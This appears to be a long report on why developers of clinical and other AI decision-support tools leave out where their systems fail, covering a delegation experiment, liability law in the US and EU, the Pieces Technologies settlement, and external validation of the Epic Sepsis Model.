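- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score of about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones.
- With full disclosure, they also saw whether the system's training data were good, which identified every poor system with certainty.

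Fifty people took part in each of six conditions, which combined either no or partial disclosure with three, six or nine poor systems. The remaining 30 people had full disclosure with nine poor systems, as a benchmark.

The partial condition resembles a market in which developers publish overall accuracy and omit anything that would show it doesn't hold in real use. A poor system with a score of 90% was right only 15% of the time. The score still helped, because a low one always meant a poor system. The table shows how often a participant would be right by delegating at random, how often by delegating only to systems with a high score, and how much the scores improved results in practice. The first two columns of percentages follow from the design, and the last column is the reported coins converted into right answers.

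| Poor systems out of ten | Delegating at random | Delegating only to high scores | Measured gain from seeing scores, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 more right answers |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 more right answers |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 more, not statistically significant |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The scores therefore made delegation a reasonable choice instead of a bad one when there were six poor systems, but with nine, it remained a bad choice even for someone who used the scores perfectly.

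Participants who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who saw only names, but they chose better systems. The benefit was large enough that participants with scores and six poor systems did about as well as those with no scores and three poor systems.

People were much worse at judging *whether* to delegate. Across the groups with no and partial disclosure, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They were right to delegate less as the number of poor systems rose, but they didn't cut back enough. Without scores, they overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected their estimates.

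With full disclosure, participants could easily spot the one good system in each ten, and they rarely chose a poor one. Yet they handed only 57.7% of their decisions to a system, although the good one was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment was not designed to separate them. The full-disclosure group, which serves as the benchmark, is also the smallest in the study.

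All of this evidence is about buyers, because the experiment had no sellers. The researchers fixed the price and decided what each system's label would show, so they did not observe any developer withholding information. They also could not test whether people treat a missing label as a bad sign, because in each condition either all ten systems had a given label or none did. Participants who delegated gave up the decision entirely, whereas users of a decision-support system receive advice and still decide.

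Partial information moved people away from poor systems, so sellers of good ones can gain from publishing it. But even with complete information, people made more than two in five decisions without using the good systems, which would reduce what a seller gains by proving that a product is good.

### Reasons to be candid

A seller who leaves failures out can lose future sales if buyers find out. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets customers retaliate, since they can stop buying everything that carries it. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they do not want to lose profitable future sales.

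Whether a seller gains by leaving failures out depends on how quickly the buyer discovers them. Suppose a hospital pays every year for a triage tool that costs nothing to supply. A developer who discloses the tool's failures earns 30 a year for as long as the hospital needs a triage tool. One who leaves them out earns 60 a year until the hospital discovers the failures and leaves. If discovery takes one year, disclosure earns more in total when the hospital needs a tool for more than two years, and if it takes five, when the hospital needs one for more than ten.

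Buyers could easily be slow to discover failures that a seller leaves out. Dranove and Jin note that buyers often cannot trace a bad result to a defect in the product, as when a patient tries to work out whether hospital staff caused a poor outcome. A nurse who sees one error among her common cases and one among her few patients on beta-blockers has the same trouble. A hospital that reviews its tool's errors by patient group would find the pattern much sooner, and its suppliers would have more reason to disclose failures to it.

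Disclosing failures may also make a product worth more. The three-tool example excludes this possibility because it fixes each tool's value in advance. The invented triage tool is right for only 54 of its 100 patients on beta-blockers. Suppose a nurse working alone would be right for 80 of them. If the documentation warns her that the tool is unreliable for these patients and she uses her own judgement instead, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.6%. The developer could reasonably charge for this improvement, even though it changed only the documentation, provided that the nurse acts on the warning and the purchaser believes that she will.

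A precise admission of failure can also be a sign of competence. To report an error rate for patients on beta-blockers, a developer must have tested the tool on them, and a knowledgeable purchaser may prefer that developer to one that leaves the caution field empty. But the advantage may not last. Dranove and Jin describe a worry that a seller who publishes good results today may have to publish again when its results are worse. This could easily apply to software that changes with every update, because a developer that publishes a full breakdown for one version will face questions if it omits one for the next.

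Field evidence from other markets supports parts of both cases. Sellers have sometimes set up disclosure themselves. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers founded a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, which gave makers of safe devices a way to stand out. Dranove and Jin also observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, much as the developer of the 60 tool does when disclosure is costly. Restaurants have generally not displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them. In their literature review, Erlei and colleagues report that food companies with healthy products tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while those with unhealthy products often do not. They also report that displaying hygiene grades led more customers to choose cleaner restaurants and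 improved hygiene.

These markets are simpler than the market for decision support, because a diner needs to understand only one grade and chooses the restaurant personally. The closest evidence comes from Brundage's audit of veterinary AI, in which most products came with none of the information Brundage looked for. When most sellers are silent, a clinic can hardly treat silence as proof of the worst quality, so a developer risks little by staying silent too. But developers would also be silent about failures if they had never looked for them. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare what developers found in their own tests with what they published.

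## Do liability and contracts discourage disclosure?

A developer that documents where its system fails also creates legal evidence. If a patient is injured, their lawyer can use the document to argue that the developer knew about the problem and sold the tool anyway. The developer's lawyer can cite the same document to argue that the hospital was warned and its staff were responsible for the injury. Which argument succeeds depends on the country, the wording and the contract.

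### One missed diagnosis, three documents

In the United States, a patient who sues over a missing warning generally has to prove that the developer knew or should have known of a risk and failed to warn of it adequately, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device must warn the professional who prescribes it, in terms that professional can understand, rather than the patient. A manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has done its duty, even if the doctor never mentions the risk to the patient. Bexis (2026), who writes for a blog that takes the defence side in such cases, finds support for the rule in every US state.

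The learned intermediary doctrine may not cover decision support, because clinicians do not prescribe triage tools. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes little case law and no clear framework for claims against AI developers. But a court could well apply the doctrine by analogy, since a developer, like a drug manufacturer, informs a professional who then decides.

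Suppose a woman with sepsis arrives at an emergency department that uses the hypothetical triage tool. She takes beta-blockers, which have kept her pulse from rising much, so the tool doesn't flag her. The nurse sends her to the waiting room, where she collapses three hours later. She survives with permanent kidney damage and sues the developer and the hospital. The developer's tests had found the tool wrong for 46 of 100 patients on beta-blockers.

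If the manual doesn't mention beta-blockers, the plaintiff's best evidence against the developer is that test report, which she has to obtain through the lawsuit. Without it, she can argue only that a careful developer would have tested the system on patients who take them. She must also prove that a warning would have changed what happened, and the nurse could help by testifying that she would have checked the medication list if warned. Courts differ on what this proof requires. Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* reports that in 2024 California's Supreme Court recognised a new way for patients to provide it in cases about prescription products.

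When a developer doesn't disclose where a tool fails, a patient's claim against the hospital is harder to prove. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that AI tools perform differently for different groups of patients, which makes it difficult to prove that a physician should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. A nurse who had seen only the 90% accuracy figure could say she had no reason to doubt the tool.

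Now suppose the manual contains only a general disclaimer that the tool supports the judgement of trained staff but does not replace it. The woman can argue that the disclaimer did not warn anyone of the risk that injured her. It may still protect the developer, because it assigns the decision to the staff.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". Physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the software's licence gave physicians the final decision and because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. The case against the physicians went forward on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result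 or reached the right answer independently.

Evans and Pasquale write in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that a disclaimer can also help a developer avoid regulation. US law excludes some decision-support software from FDA oversight if the developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. A developer could therefore label its product "not intended for use without independent review by a healthcare professional", whether or not such a review is feasible. It could then argue that the software is a service and not a product, which would put it outside product liability law. Any doctor who relied mainly on the software would be using it against its label and would be blamed.

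Evans and Pasquale propose that patients use the software's label as evidence against its developer. The patient's lawyer would ask the doctor to explain to the jury how the software reached its recommendation. If the doctor couldn't, the software would have departed from its stated design, which is a manufacturing defect however careful the developer was. The proposal is not established case law, and it relies on draft FDA guidance from 2019.

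Suppose the manual says that the tool is wrong for nearly half of patients on beta-blockers and that staff should not rely on the absence of a flag. If that warning reached the emergency department, a claim that the developer failed to warn will probably fail. The claim against the hospital becomes much stronger, because its staff had both the warning and the medication list. The hospital might reply that its nurses had never opened the manual, where the warning appeared on page 40.

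But the woman can also claim that the developer's design was defective. The warning proves that the developer knew about the errors. In most states she would still have to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. She might suggest a tool that reads the medication list and withholds its advice for these patients.

Invented figures can illustrate how a developer might compare silence with a specific warning. Suppose a court would award $1 million for the woman's injury. If a silent developer has a one-in-20 chance of losing, each injury costs it $50,000 on average. If a developer that gives the specific warning has a one-in-ten chance of losing over the design, each injury costs it $100,000 on average. But if nurses follow the warning and it prevents three out of four injuries, the average cost falls to $25,000 for every injury that silence would have allowed. A developer that expects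 nobody to read its warnings has much less reason to write them.

### How often developers lose

US developers probably face a low risk of losing injury lawsuits over their software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside medicine. They found several obstacles for patients who sue. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Federal law blocks injury claims in state courts for certain FDA-cleared devices. Patients also struggle when they can show that the software made an error but cannot identify the design flaw that caused it.

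Some claims do survive. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

A written description of where a system fails would make it easier for a patient to prove part of a claim, because it describes a pattern of errors and shows that the developer could foresee them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to write one, even though most claims fail. The lawyer would not object to a general disclaimer, because it contains no such admission.

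### What contracts have done

Contracts between developers and hospitals can also move responsibility to the user. In 2009 the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda criticised health-record software contracts in the medical journal *JAMA*. They called one type of term "hold harmless/learned intermediary" clauses, according to a Penn Medicine press release. Under a hold-harmless clause, the hospital agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for errors, even when the software is faulty.

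According to RT Magazine's *HIT manufacturers deserve more liability for medical errors*, vendors argued that clinicians should catch errors caused by faulty software because vendors cannot practise medicine. Koppel replied that software can create deadly risks that clinicians cannot foresee. This argument is strongest for failures that occur in particular contexts, since a nurse can hardly guard against a pattern that only the developer's test data reveal. CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported that the American Medical Informatics Association later called hold-harmless clauses unethical.

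Koppel also objected to non-disclosure terms. He said most contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems caused by the software, even to other hospitals that used the same product. Under such a contract, a hospital that discovered the trouble with beta-blockers could not have warned other hospitals. Politico later obtained a small sample of 11 contracts from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida, covering six of the biggest vendors. According to the Politico article, as quoted by myhealth-magazine, all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

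The two kinds of clause reinforce each other. Evans and Pasquale describe a hospital that may hold the facts about a developer's negligence but has signed away its right to sue. An injured patient could sue the developer but lacks those facts, so negligence claims tend to fall on the hospital. A private contract cannot waive the patient's right to sue over a defective product, which is one reason Evans and Pasquale favour product liability.

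Congress has since restricted gag clauses. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and an ONC rule of 2020 barred developers of certified health records from prohibiting customers from communicating about matters such as usability, security and their experience with the product. The restriction applied only to developers with certified products, so it did not cover a company that sold only a stand-alone triage tool. It also protected hospitals that wanted to speak but did not require developers to tell them anything.

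Trade secrecy has been a different obstacle for public agencies. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its developer treated the method of calculating the scores as a trade secret. The court let judges consider the scores, but it required reports containing them to include written cautions of the kind a developer might have supplied. These included warnings that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

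In 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal court let teachers pursue a claim over performance scores that the company SAS had calculated. SAS had refused to reveal its algorithms to the teachers or the school district, and the district did not audit the scores itself.

Both disputes were about how a tool calculates its scores. A developer could keep that secret and still publish error rates for each group, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for withholding the contexts in which a tool is known to fail. Secrecy does make unknown failure contexts harder for outsiders to find. Two cases are too few to establish how often suppliers use secrecy to resist audits, and there are many systems to consider. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses at US agencies, 445 of which the government classes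 as "high-impact".

### The Pieces settlement

A developer can get into legal trouble for the error rates it publishes as well as for those it omits. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output.

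In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". The office said the figures may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety, and that at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the software. It made the allegation under the state's deceptive trade practices law, so the allegation did not depend on any patient having been injured.

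Pieces signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance" lasting five years. According to State AG Report, its main terms require the company, in its marketing, to disclose any known risk of error and to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may instead have a third party substantiate the metrics.

The number of errors implied by an advertised rate can depend heavily on how the rate is defined. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors if it applied to whole summaries, or about 1,080 if it applied to individual statements and each summary contained 20 of them.

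The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the state could rescind the agreement after one year on request. Healthcare Dive reports that the company clarified that the agreement was not a financial settlement. No court ruled on whether the figures were right.

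Texas objected to a claim of very high accuracy. It would be unlikely to make the same complaint against a developer that disclosed errors in half of its patients on beta-blockers, but it would also have no figure to challenge if a developer published no error rates. The case therefore gives other companies a reason to check favorable averages before advertising them, but a company worried about liability could comply just as well by removing its numbers.

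### The European Union's new rules

The EU has changed several of the rules that make silence or a disclaimer attractive in the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and makes its developer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The corrected directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

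Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its labelling and instructions, so a specific warning could help the developer. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A patient could argue that automation bias is just as foreseeable.

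Courts must also give weight to the failure of a product meant to prevent damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. The woman with sepsis could argue that the triage tool was a kind of alarm and that it gave no warning.

The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the claimant, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital. A contract could not limit the developer's liability to the claimant either, so the licence term that helped the developer in *Sampson* would be no defence against her claim under the Directive.

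She would also find it easier to obtain the developer's test report. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets, and may require it to compile new documents from information it holds. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. When the AI Act's rules on instructions for use take effect, patients may argue that leaving a known limitation out of the instructions is such a breach.

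A developer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, regardless of what the developer itself knew. About 1,000 ordinary cases would have revealed the problem with beta-blockers, so a developer could hardly defend itself by saying that it had never looked. This standard weakens the excuse of ignorance, which can benefit a seller in an unregulated market.

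Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or personal data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves, so a person who lost a job or a benefit because of a faulty score would have to sue under another law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

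Each member state also has to put the Directive into national law, and until it does, the Directive generally does not bind private companies there. Many states are late. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished. On 4 December, Ireland had still not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Austria's bill had not reached parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

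National laws will also differ in places, with Finland rejecting the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect and Germany keeping it for most products. German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. An independent expert can first examine sensitive material such as source code or training data, so that the other side does not see it immediately. Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting on this until 14 January 2027.

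### Silence or too many warnings?

Liability could lead developers to leave out contexts where their systems fail, to avoid creating evidence of what they knew. It could also lead them to disclose too much, as Grossman warned, because another line in the manual takes almost no effort to add and might discharge a duty to warn.

There is very little evidence on which of these happens. None of the researchers cited here compared what developers write under strict and lenient liability rules, or asked developers why they left a warning out. The published documents look more like general cautions without specifics. Few of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read mention any error or harm, and Aidoc's sample card is similarly general. A developer might write this way to get the protection of a disclaimer without the risk of an admission, but it might also have commercial reasons for silence,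 or have never tested for contexts in which the system fails.

The argument that liability leads to over-warning comes mainly from a related problem, the alerts that prescribing software displays when two drugs may interact. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* examines what these alerts mean for malpractice law. But developers might behave differently with documents, because an alert takes up a doctor's time whenever it appears, unlike a sentence in a manual.

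Veterinary AI provides a rough test of whether fear of lawsuits is the main reason developers stay silent. US courts generally treat animals as property and often limit compensation to their market value, so a developer has less to lose from a missed diagnosis in a dog than in a person. Yet Brundage's audit found that most veterinary developers disclosed none of the information it looked for. This suggests that liability is not the main cause, although low liability also gives these developers little reason to warn anyone.

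The Directive should make both silence and long lists of warnings less rewarding for developers in Europe, since a court can order a developer to produce its test results, and warnings cannot excuse a defective product. The most reliable protection would be to repair the failure or stop the tool from giving advice where it is known to fail. Developers may still prefer to wait to see how strictly courts apply the rules, and the first judgments are probably years away.

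## What do developers not know about their own systems' failures?

Developers may keep quiet about some conditions in which they know their systems fail, because of commercial incentives and legal risk, but many other such conditions may be undocumented because nobody has found them. Developers typically test a system on past cases from a few sites, and several kinds of failure are hard to detect in such tests.

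### Why failure contexts are hard to find before release

A very large test set can still contain few cases from a particular group. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Of these, 363 were for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and 23 of those involved sepsis. Only those 23 stays can be used to measure how often a model misses sepsis in this group.

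Failures that depend on a combination of characteristics are even harder to find. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they take beta-blockers or came by ambulance, can combine in 1,024 ways. A test set of 1,000 patients averages less than one patient per combination, so the developer has to guess which combinations matter.

*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, attributes uneven performance in real use to differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality. If the developer of the invented triage tool tested it only in hospitals with electronic pulse monitors, the developer could not tell from the results how it would perform where nurses count the pulse by hand and round it to the nearest ten.

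Medical practice changes after a model is tested. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that even an unchanged model can get worse over time. The model may also change practice. Sepsis alerts may prompt clinicians to order antibiotics and cultures, which researchers then use to identify who had sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) warn that this can make a model look more accurate than it is.

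Finally, developers test the uses they have in mind. The pneumonia model's forecasts for patients with asthma were sound, so testing them would not have exposed the danger of using them to decide who gets intensive care.

### What 20 cases can show

Suppose a test set holds 20 patients from an important context, and the tool is wrong for two of them. The measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The tool could therefore be wrong for very few patients in that context or for nearly a third of them.

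| Errors in 20 cases | Measured error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 23% to 68% |

Twenty cases would probably be enough to reveal the triage tool's problem with beta-blockers. The developer would expect about nine errors at an error rate of 46%, compared with about one at the usual rate of 6%.

A smaller failure is easier to miss. Suppose a tool is wrong for 18% of patients in some group, three times its usual rate of 6%, and the developer investigates any group with at least three errors in 20 cases. The developer will miss this group about 27% of the time. The developer will also investigate about 12% of groups with the usual error rate, or one or two in every dozen. With 20 errors in 200 cases, the confidence interval for the error rate would narrow to between 6% and 15%.

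The same arithmetic applies to the 23 sepsis cases in Michigan. If a model caught 14 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 61%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 39% to 80%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies health-record software to a large share of US hospitals, and its sepsis model became one of the most widely used in the country. Outside researchers discovered some of the model's most important weaknesses only after hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

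Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018. The software repeatedly calculates a score from 0 to 100 during a patient's stay, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model did not need FDA review, and, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, no formal system monitored how it performed across hospitals.

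*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The study identified sepsis in 2,552 stays, using either a national surveillance definition or diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs, and then checked whether the model's scores had warned of it.

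The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

Most of the 843 patients whom the model caught had already received timely antibiotics. The remaining 183 had not, and an alert could have helped them most. They made up 7% of all patients with sepsis. MedCity News (2021) wrongly reported this figure as the share of clinicians' missed cases that the model found.

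Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and that it published accuracy figures on a website for customers.

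The argument about thresholds is weak. Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for use in the hospital, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at 6 and would have missed more. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold chosen.

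The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

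Kamran and colleagues found that the measured performance of the sepsis model's first version depended heavily on which scores they included. With every score up to the patient's discharge, the AUC was 0.87. With only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they excluded all scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the model caught only 20% of cases. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as possibly "cribbing" doctors' suspicions. The AUC may also have fallen partly because the record contains less information earlier in a stay.

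A nurse can recognize this failure context by checking whether anyone has ordered antibiotics or a blood culture. If nobody has, she should give the score little weight, even though an early warning would be most useful then.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The first version of the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. A developer with data from three health systems would struggle to find such a pattern, because three sites are too few to separate the effects of different hospital characteristics.

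Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that Epic said did not exist when it built the first model. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients.

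Wong and colleagues tested the second version in 2026 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The second version performed better than the first at every site.

| Version and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| First version, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, Michigan, 2021 study | 0.63 |
| First version, Michigan, scores before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 |
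| First version, four health systems, 2026 study | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second version, four health systems, 2026 study | 0.82–0.92 |

The researchers' results for the second version were close to Epic's own figures. The model also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

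In its own tests of the second version, Epic found that scores were unreliable in the first hour of a patient's visit if no blood count was available, and it advised hospitals not to use them. Staff can recognise when this warning applies, but the number of patients it affects depends on how quickly each hospital's laboratory works. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore gives an early warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

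Wong and colleagues suspect that the second version is worse at predicting sepsis that begins in hospital than sepsis that patients arrive with, but they did not measure the two separately. They found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the rate of sepsis, but at one site the category "other race" contained only seven sepsis cases among 103,818 encounters. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

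*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) looked beyond sepsis. It combined 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUC for five tools:

- 0.79 for predicting that a patient will deteriorate
- 0.76 for end-of-life care
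- 0.70 for unplanned readmission
- 0.65 for sepsis
- 0.62 for missed appointments

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's reported figures, and for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care they fell below Epic's confidence intervals. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. The first point is fair for sepsis, because the review's search ended in August 2025, before the four-site study appeared. But Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic's opioid risk score at three health systems and found very low sensitivity despite a good AUC of 0.815.

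Little in this history proves that Epic hid a failure it knew about. Its original figures were correct by its own definition, and it gave them to customers. But ignorance does not fully excuse Epic. It used the times of clinicians' actions to date the onset of sepsis, so it could probably have checked how the model performed before those actions without data on new patients. No public document shows whether anyone at Epic considered doing so.

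### Who writes the documentation?

Even when someone at a developer knows about a failure, the person who writes the document still has to learn of it. Researchers have studied this mainly through interviews, which can reveal obstacles but not how common they are.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments ask suppliers to complete. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine of them from suppliers. Most of the nine were senior executives. One led marketing, and only one, a chief technology officer, had a plainly technical title. The sample is small and came through the coalition of governments that created the form, so other suppliers may have different people complete it.

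Suppliers often treated the form as a marketing tool or a low-risk obligation. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry where agencies look for products, and suppliers generally have to submit one to join the coalition. Because they complete it to win business, they have little incentive to describe errors. Other reasons for disclosing little that emerged from the interviews were legal risk, competition, uncertainty about how readers would interpret the answers, and little reward for detail. The completed forms often lacked the information on design and evaluation that an agency would need, and the coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether suppliers had answered every question.

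*A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), a study of how software documentation gets reviewed, describes technical writers at companies who have to persuade developers to read drafts and then negotiate over their comments. Managers rarely see or reward this effort because project-tracking tools do not record it. These writers cannot discover failures independently, so they depend on busy engineers to mention them.

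Developers can also lose knowledge of their systems' limits by documenting them late. *TechOps* (2025), which tested documentation templates for the EU's AI Act, found that practitioners did not yet document systems consistently from design through to use. Many, especially those without legal training, did not know what the Act required. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, cites a field study in which poor records of how a team had chosen its inputs and metrics left people unsure what the evaluation results meant. A developer who writes down a model's limits a year later may be unable to reconstruct what the tests covered. The same review reports that practitioners increasingly document incidents that users report, which should help them learn about failures after release.

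Developers tend to document what a model can do more fully than where it fails. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), Liang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 32,000 model cards found a section on risks and limitations in only 17% of them. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was 39%. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with documentation frameworks and ten model cards, and found that developers emphasised capabilities and reliability while neglecting fairness, explainability and user autonomy. Ten cards are too few for a reliable rate, but the neglect of fairness matters because comparing groups is one of the main ways to find the contexts in which a system fails.

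Earlier research treated these omissions mostly as a problem of organisation. Heger and colleagues found in 2022 that practitioners struggled to decide on a document's scope, audience and level of detail. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, argue that such research assumed the relevant facts were available and developers only needed time, guidance and support to write them down. The 17 developers of generative models on open platforms whom they interviewed had more basic doubts. They did not always know which properties of a model they could feasibly measure, and existing tests often failed to capture what their models could do or what risks they posed.

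### General-purpose models divide the knowledge

The developer of a sepsis model can at least test the model's one main task. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every use, because other companies build the model into their own products and users ask it about almost anything. The company that deploys the model sees how people use it, but usually knows little about the training data and may not be able to examine how the model works.

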